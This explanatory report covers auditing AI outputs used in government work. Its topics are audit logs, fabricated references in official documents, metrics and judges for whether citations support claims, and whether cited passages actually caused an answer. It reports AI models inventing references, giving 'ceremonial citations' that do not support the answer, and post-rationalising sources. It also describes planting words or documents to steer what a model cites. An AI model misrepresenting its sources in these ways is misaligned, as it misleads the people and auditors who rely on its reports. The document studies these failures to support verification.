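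The paper's evidence for the design is a small open-source library that implements part of it. The library shows that developers can add such a log with little code, but not how the log performs in an agency with thousands of users. The paper calls for field experiments on whether audit trails change anyone's behaviour.

### An audit step by step

The use layer gives auditors tools to verify the chain, pick out the entries for one model or period and compare versions. How they should use those tools is largely settled by older auditing practice. Azarang notes that, under auditing standards, asking people counts as weak evidence. An auditor should combine people's answers with inspecting the records or with reperformance, which means doing the work again, and should treat undocumented work as not done.

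Applied to the headquarters and its bridge questions, an audit could run as follows.

1. Draw a sample. The auditor picks answers at random from the whole period, then one statement at random from each. The system's owners have no say in the choice.
2. Trace backwards. For each statement, the auditor follows the five links to the original record and notes where the trail breaks. An empty field counts as a break.
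3. Trace forwards. The auditor picks a record that has changed, such as a bridge whose rating the engineer has lowered from 70 tonnes to 50. From there the task is to find every survey, answer and order that relied on the old figure.
4. Replay the query. The auditor runs the same search on the index as it stood, then gives the stored passages and instructions to the same version of the model.
5. Look for outputs that left no log. The auditor takes movement orders and staff papers from the files, asks which ones drew on an AI system, and looks for the matching entries.

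Empty fields deserve attention because automated checks may miss them. In the case that prompted Azarang's study, the field identifying the system under test was blank in all fourteen evidence records behind a release, and the organisation's own checks did not flag this.

The forward trace is the most urgent part after an error, because the headquarters needs it to know whom to warn. It is also the hardest to complete. A planner may have copied the sentence about the bridge into a briefing without its marker, and another officer may have saved that briefing to the document collection, where the software now retrieves it as a source. The log contains the original answer and the later retrieval, but nothing connects them unless someone recorded the copying. Auditors can search for the wording, but they may miss a paraphrase, as they may when searching training text.

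A replay can give a different answer even when the log is accurate, because the software may choose words at random and some variation can remain even with a fixed seed. Replaying the query many times is more informative. If the original answer was "Yes" but only 3 of 100 replays give that answer, the original was a fluke or the log is missing something that influenced it. Replay also requires the model to still be available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

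Auditors have to start looking for unlogged outputs outside the system, because a sample from the log contains only outputs that the log captured. Staff may have used an unapproved tool, a practice known as shadow AI. The Cipher Brief describes this less as bad behaviour than as a sign that the organisation has not given its staff secure, usable tools. Many unlogged answers may therefore be evidence of problems with the official tool more than of staff misconduct.

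Auditors should also compare what an organisation promises with what its records contain. Azarang did this for 15 public software projects, chosen because they use tools meant to tie each release to evidence about it. Seven published their releases in a form that left nothing to check. Of the seven he could measure, five delivered everything declared in their configuration.

### How much a sample can show

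Small losses at each link add up. If each of the five links survives 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all five survive is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. So roughly one trace in ten breaks somewhere, even though every office responsible for a link could report a 98% success rate. For 99% of traces to be complete, each link would have to survive about 99.8% of the time.

Failures may well not be independent, because one server fault can wipe out several links in the same trace. Such clustering slightly raises the share of traces that are complete. That share would be 98% if all the failures fell on the same traces, and 90% if no two fell on the same trace. Independent failures give a result close to the 90% worst case.

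A sample gives the auditor an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the auditor checks 300 independently sampled traces and all are complete. If the true rate of broken traces is p, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, and it is lower at higher rates, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When no broken traces are found, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. A single broken trace among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

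Traces from the same answer are not independent, because the citations in an answer share a search, a model version, a set of instructions and a log entry. If the software failed to write the log entry, every trace from that answer fails, and if it wrote the entry, one successful trace means the others will probably succeed too. An auditor who traces 20 citations in each of 15 answers therefore has fewer than 300 independent observations. In the extreme case where citations from the same answer always succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 15, and the upper bound is about 18%.

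Most cases lie in between. Survey statisticians divide the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between items in the same group. With 20 citations per answer and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 300 citations count as about 103 independent ones and the bound is about 3%. Taking one statement from each of 300 answers avoids most of the problem, though answers that draw on the same survey can still fail together.

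Even a proper sample only supports a claim about whether the trail is complete for the period and system version from which the auditor drew it. A figure with a complete trail can still be wrong.

### Where the trail breaks off

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to traceability in defence. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people with specific permission. As The Cipher Brief points out, a system may draw on sources that its user has no authority to see, so a summary can reveal protected information. If the software hides those sources, the user has a citation she cannot open, and the auditor may not have access either.

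A colleague with the right clearance can instead follow the trail and report whether it holds. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for organisations that cannot share their logs. The holder publishes a signed reference to an entry, with its hash and a few harmless details, and an auditor can confirm that the entry exists and has not changed. The hash protects a long report better than a short fact. Someone who knows that a hidden entry contains only a bridge's load rating can compute the hashes of 40, 50, 60 and 70 tonnes and see which one matches, unless the software mixed a secret random value into the hash.

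When a system uses web grounding, the site's owner can edit or delete a cited page within the hour. Researchers who study suppliers' websites have the same problem, so they keep detailed records. Azarang stored a hash and a date for every page he consulted. Abraham and Bucknall kept the address, the date of access and the exact passage behind every score. Where a page had changed, they turned to the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. But the archive may have no copy from the time the system used the page, so an agency that relies on web pages needs to save what its software retrieves at the time of retrieval.

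The supplier holds much of the record. An agency that uses a commercial model over a network can log its own question and the reply, but it may never see the supplier's hidden instructions, safety filters or method of routing requests between models. Signed pointers would help too, if the contract requires the supplier to keep the underlying entries and show them to an investigator.

Suppliers can also change a model without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update, a term that also covers changes to the instructions, filters and search components around the model. They compared the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models. All nine provide dated or numbered version names, but many users call the model by a general name, which the supplier can switch to another version. Over nineteen months, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented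 releases in succession. Only two of the nine companies publish a list of the version each general name currently refers to.

None of the nine companies in the study gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the company's published safety tests. The version name in the reply is the supplier's own claim, so a log that copies it accurately may still be wrong. The study relied on public information, and a defence ministry may obtain better terms by contract. Such verification is technically possible, at least in principle. Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, identifies each version by a hash and lets users call old versions by that hash. An agency that runs a model on its own servers can compute the hash of the model files itself.

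## Fabricated and misattributed references in official documents

An auditor with a complete log can follow a marker back to the document that the software retrieved. Readers of most official reports have only a list of references. Premise 1 of the citation argument, that the listed works exist, is the easiest of the six to check. In 2025 and 2026, outside readers found that it was false for documents from several governments.

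People tend to call any bad reference a fabrication, but there are four separate faults.

| Fault | In the bridge example | What a search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | The answer cites a route survey that nobody compiled | Nothing |
| Real work, wrong details | The survey exists, but the reference gives the wrong year or the wrong office | A near match |
| Dead link | The address no longer opens the survey | Perhaps the survey at another address, or an archived copy |
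| Real work that does not say what the answer claims | The survey exists and gives 50 tonnes | An exact match |

A dead link is weak evidence that someone invented the source, because organisations often rebuild their websites, although an invented address won't open either. Wrong details can come from a clerk's mistake as easily as from a language model. The last fault is a failure of premise 2, and checking whether a source exists won't catch it.

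### Why language models invent references

References are easy to imitate because those in the training text follow a few fixed patterns, such as surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume and pages. When a model writes a reference from parametric memory, it predicts each part in turn. If thousands of papers cite a work, its details appear together so often that the model usually reproduces them correctly. If only two papers cite it, the model has learned little about that work but a good deal about the field, including who publishes in it, in which journals, and what titles are typical. The model may then combine a real author and a real journal with an invented title, or put a genuine title under the wrong journal.

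Asking for a set number of sources can make fabrication more likely. If a user asks for five sources and only two exist, the most probable text after the second item in a numbered list is a third item. Identifiers are especially prone to error because the DOI (digital object identifier) that a publisher registers for an article often ends in characters that nobody could work out from the title.

RAG prevents most of this, because the software supplies the title and link and the model does not have to write them. If the model writes the number 9 when the search returned eight passages, the software can detect the mistake by counting. But an invented reference can still reach the reader in several ways:

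- The search finds nothing useful, and the model answers from parametric memory, references included.
- The model mentions a work in its running text ("a 2019 engineering study found") without attaching a marker.
- A retrieved document contains a false reference, and the model repeats it.
- Someone pastes a finished draft into a chatbot and asks it to complete the footnotes.

Each report with false references that an agency adds to its library makes its software more likely to retrieve a false reference. The software will link correctly to the report, but the reader will have no warning that a study it cites doesn't exist.

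### Reports from four governments and an EU agency

An early case was the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report of May 2025. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that several of the studies cited in the MAHA report did not exist. It also reports that at least 21 of the 522 footnotes had dead links, though a dead link does not necessarily mean that the source was fabricated.

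In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte cited nonexistent works in a report on the welfare compliance system for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model, and it repaid part of its fee. Press accounts differ on the amount, and some appear to confuse Australian with US dollars, or the refund with the whole fee. Deloitte's health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also cited papers that readers could not find. The firm said it had used AI selectively, to support a small number of citations.

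ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a report in which 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least 6 of its 67 references proved false.

The counts work out at about 4% for the MAHA report's dead links, 5% for ENISA and 9% for South Africa. They measure different faults, and two are minimums, so they don't show which document was worst. They also don't show how often official documents contain false references, because outsiders found these faults in documents that interested them. Nobody keeps a tally of the reports that readers checked and found correct, or of the many more that nobody checked. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to check every reference in a random sample of official documents by the same rules. To measure the effect of chatbots, they would also need a sample from before chatbots,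 because human authors have always got some references wrong.

A fault rate of 5% is easy to miss. A reader who looks up ten of ENISA's 492 footnotes at random has a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad footnote, the reader would have to look up more than 50.

### The health department's grant notices

The fullest public record comes from a US lawsuit over sex education grants. Congress set up the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distributes. By law, three-quarters of the grant funding must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones.

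On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications on new terms. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices define as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later HHS cancelled most of the existing grants, 53 of 67 according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds*.

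Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, stated in a declaration that five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be made up. The other three were not in the journals named, but their titles resembled those of articles in different journals.

The plaintiffs' brief, which Public Citizen (2026) published, adds that the authors named in the notices had written those similar articles. It also argues that two of the real articles would not have helped HHS. A notice cites one of them on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the article is about infections among adults with several partners. The brief concludes that it is "reasonable to infer" that HHS used AI to draft the notices.

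That inference is plausible. Combining a real author with a nearly right title and the wrong journal is a typical error for a model writing from parametric memory, especially on a subject with little literature. The notices acknowledge a "near absence" of education standards for body literacy. But a person citing half-remembered reading could also have produced the three nearly correct references, and people sometimes invent sources too. If HHS kept drafting records, they would settle the matter.

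Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 19 August. In a passage on body literacy, his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes the notices as citing studies that appear not to exist, or not to support the claims made for them, and calls this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI. His evidence about the articles came from one side's lawyer, and HHS had not rebutted it. He cautioned that conclusions reached on an expedited timetable, without the full administrative record, might change. HHS had argued that a full discussion of the merits was not possible in an emergency hearing.

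The references take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion. Cooper held that the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal test by which US courts set aside agency decisions that are unreasonable or not reasonably explained. He found several of its terms too vague to follow. The evidence before him indicated that teaching only abstinence does not generally reduce teenage pregnancy, and HHS had barely acknowledged that it was changing its policy. He would probably have reached the same result if all seven articles had been genuine, but the false references added to his doubts about whether HHS had any good evidence for requiring body literacy.

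HHS probably could not fix the problem by finding real studies now that it has published the notices, because US courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. Cooper applied this rule when the government's lawyers tried at the hearing to soften the new requirements.

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from applying the new policy until he gives a final ruling. It does not restore the cancelled grants, because he was unsure that his court had the power to do so. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) puts the value of those grants at nearly $70 million. The New Republic's headline, *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*, is misleading because the order does not mention AI or studies. In late September, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen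 pregnancy prevention* (2026) said a decision on the cancelled grants was still pending. It also cited a letter from members of Congress saying that HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million, with less than a week of the financial year left.

### Automatic existence checks

One lawyer can look up seven references by hand. For a report with hundreds, a program can make the first pass.

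1. The program extracts each reference and splits it into author, title, journal, year and any identifier.
2. If there is an identifier, such as a DOI for an article or an ISBN for a book, the program fetches the record registered under it and compares the details. It is not enough that the identifier works, because an invented DOI may happen to belong to another article.
3. If there is no identifier, the program searches for the title and author in library catalogues and in registers of scholarly articles such as Crossref.
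4. For a web page, it requests the address. If the page doesn't open, the program looks for a copy in a web archive, which would show that the page once existed.
5. It sorts the references into those it found, those it found with different details and those it did not find. A person then looks at the last two groups.

The results depend on how strictly the program compares details. If it had accepted any similar title, it could have passed the three misattributed articles in the HHS notices. Requiring every field to match exactly would have caught them, but would also flag every genuine reference with a misspelt name. A better program compares the journal separately from the title, so the reviewer can see that the title is close and the journal is wrong.

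A reference that the program can't find may still be genuine. Government reports cite consultants' papers, speeches, local plans and old circulars, many of which aren't in any catalogue. Suppose a report has 500 references, 25 of them invented, and the program flags 24 of the invented ones along with 10% of the genuine ones. The reviewer then has to check about 72 references, about two-thirds of which are genuine. After enough false alarms, a busy reviewer may start to ignore the flags.

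The route survey and the engineer's notes are unpublished, so no public catalogue lists them. The headquarters can check references to them only against its own register. This check works only if staff enter each document when they create it, because a genuine survey missing from the register would look invented.

For classified documents, the check has to run on the classified network, because a query to an outside catalogue could reveal what the agency is reading. If a reviewer doesn't have access to a report, a colleague with the right clearance has to do the check, because even confirming that the report exists may disclose a secret.

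Planted documents pass existence checks because they do exist. An adversary who puts a false route survey on a convincing website gives the model a real document to cite. If several chatbots tend to invent the same title, an adversary can publish a paper under that title, and citations of it will then pass the check. Even without an adversary, an invented article can gain a catalogue entry once a few people have cited it, because some catalogues create entries from the reference lists of other works.

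Dates help a little in detecting planted documents. If a survey dated 2019 first appeared online last week, the program can flag it for a closer look, but it would also flag a genuine 2019 survey that somebody has only just scanned.

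## Whether the source supports the statement

If an answer gives the bridge's rating as 70 tonnes but cites a genuine route survey that rates it at 50, the citation will still pass an existence check. To catch the error, someone has to test premise 2 of the citation argument, that the source supports the statement.

### Verifiability, support and truth

A statement is verifiable if a reader can check it against an identified source. "The bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]" is verifiable if the marker leads to this bridge's row in the table, even if the row gives a different rating. A statement has citation support only when the cited passage, read in context, has the same meaning. Some readers may be unable to verify a supported statement, for example because they aren't cleared to open the survey.

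The usual definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies particular parts of a collection along with it, such as a paragraph or a table row, and an ordinary listener agrees, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". Here P is those parts and s is the statement, read as of a given time.

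The listener first has to work out what the statement means in the conversation. "It is rated at 70 tonnes" can't be checked until the listener knows which bridge "it" refers to. Trained annotators who applied the definition reached moderate to high agreement, so even careful people sometimes disagree about whether a passage supports a statement.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, because support and truth can come apart in both directions:

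- A true statement can lack support. The answer says that the bridge has two lanes, which is correct, but cites a table that lists only load ratings.
- A false statement can have support. The answer says 70 tonnes and the survey says 70 tonnes, but the compiler miscopied the engineer's 50.

A perfect support check would flag the harmless statement about lanes and pass the dangerous one about the load.

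### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test that gives a whole answer two scores for how well its sources support it. ALCE treats each sentence as a statement.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise.

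Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation scores 1 if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage can't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations support it just as well without it.

The table applies both rules to an answer with five sentences and seven citations.

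| Statement | What the passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [1]. | 1 gives the rating | 1 | [1] scores 1 |
| It has two lanes, and engineers last inspected it in March [2][3]. | 2 gives the lanes, 3 the inspection | 1 | [2] and [3] score 1 |
| The approach road is paved and 6 metres wide [4][5]. | 4 gives both facts, 5 only the paving | 1 | [4] scores 1, [5] scores 0 |
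| The bridge opened in 1974, and engineers strengthened it in 2011 [6][7]. | 6 gives the opening, 7 is about another bridge | 0 | [6] and [7] score 0 |
| A 60-tonne vehicle can cross. | No citation | 0 | None to score |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Precision is 4 out of 7, or 57%. Researchers often combine the two by taking their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 59% here.

Passages 5 and 6 score nothing, although passage 5 confirms that the road is paved and passage 6 gives the right year. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not count partial support. If every citation that supports at least part of its statement were counted, the precision of the same answer would be 6 out of 7, or 86%.

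The choice of rule makes as much difference with real models. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and got a precision of 39.5% by ALCE's rule and 72.3% by its own. A supplier's claim of "72% citation precision" therefore means little unless the supplier also publishes the rule it used.

Neither score reflects how much a statement matters. The planner will act on the uncited last sentence, but it lowers recall no more than an uncited sentence about paving would. A system can also score well without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives an almost perfect citation score, which is why ALCE also measures whether the answer is correct and reads well.

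### Dropped conditions, merged sources and whole documents

Suppose the survey rates the bridge at 70 tonnes for single vehicles at walking pace, and the answer is only "The bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]". The bridge and the number are both right, and many listeners would agree that, according to the survey, the bridge is rated at 70 tonnes. But a planner with a convoy moving at normal speed will take the statement to cover the convoy, and the survey's rating doesn't. The passage fails to support the statement as she will read it, because a rating given under certain conditions does not imply the same rating without them.

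If she had asked whether one recovery vehicle could creep across, her question would have supplied the condition, and the same passage would have supported the same sentence. A checker given the sentence and the passage but not the question can't distinguish the two cases.

Partial support is easier to deal with. An evaluator can split the sentence about 1974 and 2011 into two claims, pass the first and fail the second. Splitting doesn't help with the dropped condition, because the missing words are not in the statement. It also doesn't help when "likely, with low confidence" in an intelligence report becomes "likely" in the answer, or when a finding about one brigade becomes a finding about the army.

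Some statements depend on several facts. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a total running time of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* films, the sum of 178, 179 and 201. Besides adding the times, the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. A planner could similarly add the weights of a tractor, a trailer and its load from three documents and get 60 tonnes. The documents support that total only if the weights are given on the same basis, for instance all with fuel.

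Citing a whole document makes support hard to judge. If page 12 of a 200-page survey gives 70 tonnes for single vehicles and page 140 gives 50 for convoys, a reader given a citation to the entire survey has to find both. ALCE uses 100-word passages, partly because people can verify them more easily. But short passages can omit conditions. If the words "single vehicles at walking pace" are in a note at the foot of the table, the software may separate the table from its note. The model then receives the table without the condition, and a checker or planner who reads only the cited passage will accept the statement.

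### Entailment models and language-model judges

Checking thousands of citations by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers mostly use software. One such tool is an entailment model, a language model that developers train on pairs of texts to judge whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a citation, a program supplies the cited passages as the first text and the statement as the second.

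ALCE uses an entailment model called TRUE, whose verdicts matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Agreement figures like these can make a checker look better than it is. If 90% of the statements in a test are supported, a program that passes every statement will agree with people 90% of the time without catching any unsupported ones. A buyer should ask what share of unsupported statements the checker catches and how many supported ones it wrongly flags.

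The alternative is to use a general language model as a judge. The program gives it the statement, the source and a rubric (written criteria), and asks for a verdict, usually with reasons. A judge can also consider the user's question and several pages of context, which helps it notice when a statement leaves out a condition. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compared such a judge with people on 100 checks of support and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. They then used it for about 80,000 checks because human checking would have cost too much.

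The US standards institute NIST is developing judges that examine each citation for several faults. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes an experimental research tool that reads a fixed set of documents chosen by people, writes a report with citations, and runs three automatic checks, called probes, on every citation:

- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim? (NIST's term covers support only, not whether the model drew on the source.)
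- Completeness: does the text convey the source's full message, or has the writer picked out the convenient part?
- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough to carry the claim?

The 70-tonne statement could pass the first probe, because the survey contains that rating for that bridge. It should fail the second because it leaves out the condition, and the third because it applies a rating for single vehicles to every vehicle. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), a set of webinar slides, gives "suggests" turning into "proves" as its example of a completeness failure. The tool stores each verdict and its reasons in an audit trail, so a reviewer can see why a citation passed.

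Suppliers have already begun to promote the project. *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI* is by Buccigrossi, chief technology officer of TCG, a company that builds systems for US agencies. He says that the fixed collection establishes "an absolute ground truth", so that a claim either has explicit support in the text or is an error. That is too strong, because a fixed collection can contain errors such as the miscopied survey. He also says that the system rewrites text that gets a low score, but NIST's slides list such corrections as a next step, along with measuring whether the probes make reports more accurate.

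### VeriCite step by step

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, use an entailment model while the system is still composing the answer. In the bridge example, their method would work like this:

1. The search returns five passages, and the model writes a first answer with citations. A program splits the answer into statements and has TRUE compare each one with the passages it cites. It deletes any statement that fails.
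2. The model considers each passage separately and decides whether it helps to answer the question. For each useful passage, it writes a short answer from that passage alone. TRUE checks these statements too, and the program attaches the passage's number to those that pass. The model no longer has to choose the citation.
3. The model receives the surviving statements with their markers, as well as the question and the original passages. It puts the statements in order, removes duplicates and combines citations, under an instruction not to change what any statement says.

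No check follows the third step. If the model shortens "70 tonnes for single vehicles at walking pace" to "70 tonnes" while tidying up, the sentence will still carry the marker from the earlier check, although TRUE checked only the longer version.

Qian and colleagues tested the method with five fairly small open models on four sets of questions. On explanatory questions, citation F1 was on average 11.4 points higher than with the best competing method, but still only 40% to 59%. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, one model's citation F1 was 77.7% with the entailment checks and 68.9% without them. The share of correct answers found was 41.6% either way, so the checks improved the citations without making the answers more correct.

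### When judges disagree or share the writer's errors

Two judges can both work correctly and still disagree about the 70-tonne statement if they use different rubrics. One may check whether the figure appears in the source, and the other whether the statement keeps the source's conditions. An agency that uses judges has to choose a standard first. It can then send the remaining disagreements to someone who understands load ratings.

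Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 statements lack support. A judge that catches 8 of them leaves 2 in the text. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, it may miss the same kinds of error it made when writing, such as dropping a condition stated in the source. It may then catch only 4 and leave 6 in the text. A supplier that uses this judge for its own report will also put the unsupported share at about 4% instead of 10%.

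Qian and colleagues compared three checkers on 200 questions. Citation F1 was 80.1% with TRUE, 79.2% with the much larger language model DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0% when the answering model checked its own work. The last score may be lower because the model makes the same errors when checking as when answering, or because a small general model is a weak checker. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have two equally capable models each check its own answers and the other's.

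A similar problem arises when developers improve a system with the same checker that later scores it. TRUE filters VeriCite's statements and is also ALCE's standard scorer. If TRUE produced VeriCite's scores, any mistake it tends to miss would pass both the filter and the test. Even so, the improvement may still be real. Gao and colleagues had a program generate four answers to each question and keep the one with the best automatic recall score, and human raters also found the citations in the chosen answers better.

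### Support rates in deployed systems

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang published an early audit of AI search engines that used human raters. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages get cited by such engines, calls the audit foundational and credits it with showing that answers can look better supported than they are. Also in 2023, Gao and colleagues found that about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explanatory questions lacked full support. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

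The SourceCheckup study tested whether the sources chatbots cited supported their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval. Medical guidance, like benefit rules, depends on conditions and exceptions. But models have seen far more published medicine in training than internal government guidance, so they may do worse on government guidance.

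*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined AI answers to questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%.

That figure includes answers with no source at all, so it doesn't measure support alone. Gemini accounts for much of it, with problems in 72% of its answers and no direct link in 42%. The rate for the other three assistants works out at about 18%. The questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this prompted Gemini to claim sources it had not linked to. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which make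 an answer look well researched but don't support it when checked. A government library would exclude the satire and discussion forums that some answers cited, but an answer could still cite the wrong paragraph of a genuine document.

Deep-research tools, which run many searches and write long reports, are closer to staff work. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine configurations of commercial search and research products. In deep-research mode, 79% of GPT-5's citations supported their statements, compared with 58% of Perplexity's. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. These figures depend on the judge with the 0.62 correlation, and the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. But the study used the same scoring method for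 every product, so judge error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the best and the worst. An agency therefore can't assume that an average for AI research tools applies to the one it is buying. More than half of the questions were about contested public debates, which are a poor guide to how a tool handles regulations.

An analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, found that answers can become more accurate while their cited sources support them less often. The start-up Oumi checked each sentence against its cited sources, using its own model as the judge. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results for 4,326 searches. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links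 rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. The Miami Herald says an answer failed if the linked sites did not completely support it, so some failures had partial support. Google says the study has "serious holes". If the pattern holds elsewhere, an agency that sees accuracy improve after a model update can't assume that the citations have improved too.

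Some reported failure rates are lower. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues that classified about 11% of 98,020 individual claims as insufficiently supported. The study split answers into very small claims, which tends to give a lower failure rate than counting whole answers. If answers contain ten claims each, and every claim has an independent 11% chance of being insufficiently supported, about 69% of answers will contain at least one such claim.

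The newest study, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), tested six current systems, including one called Astra, on whether earlier papers had already studied a question. Even when the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match (68%). With so few claims, the margin of error runs from 38% to 100%. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Self-checking would therefore leave 14 claims, 5 of them wrong.

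The 68% applies only to claims of a close match, which are easy to overstate, not to statements in general. But government staff often need that kind of judgement. A caseworker may ask whether an earlier ruling covers the claimant's situation, and the system may cite a ruling on a related point as if it settled the matter. The ruling would be genuine and on the right subject, so the caseworker would have to read it closely to notice that it doesn't settle the matter.

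## Whether the answer came from the source it cites

Even if the survey fully supports "The bridge is rated at 70 tonnes [2]", the model may have produced the number from parametric memory. Premise 3 of the citation argument, that the statement came from the source, would then be false, but the answer would look the same.

### Citation faithfulness and post-rationalisation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited passage must be among those the software retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. Checking whether the passage supports the statement does not test for that causal effect.

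If the model writes the answer from memory and then finds a passage to fit, the citation is a post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. A model can write this without consulting any document, then cite a passage that says so, or even one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. A reader would see that the nightlife passage does not support the answer, but could not tell whether the model had used the other passage to produce it. Some systems write the whole answer before they search for sources, so their citations are unfaithful by design.

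Researchers use "attribution" to mean finding a source that supports an output or one that caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first corroborative and the second contributive. Corroborative attribution depends only on the output and the source, so the survey would support the sentence about the bridge even if a clerk had typed it. Contributive attribution depends on what the model would have produced without the source. The paper defines it for training data, but the same question applies to retrieved passages. A faithful citation has to be both corroborative and contributive.

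### Four planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to another passage.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite. The passage that it did cite stays in place.
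3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the doctored passage.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the program added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

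The table gives the share of statements whose citation moved. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The other three are search agents trained from it.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
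| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These rates measure the effect of the planted words only if the citation would not have changed without them. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each doctored run with a control run that left the words out. For the results in the table, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the software always picked the most probable next word, so the model would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

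Another version of the test would have looked misleadingly alarming without the control. The program planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. The base model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the program had chosen only passages that the answer already cited.

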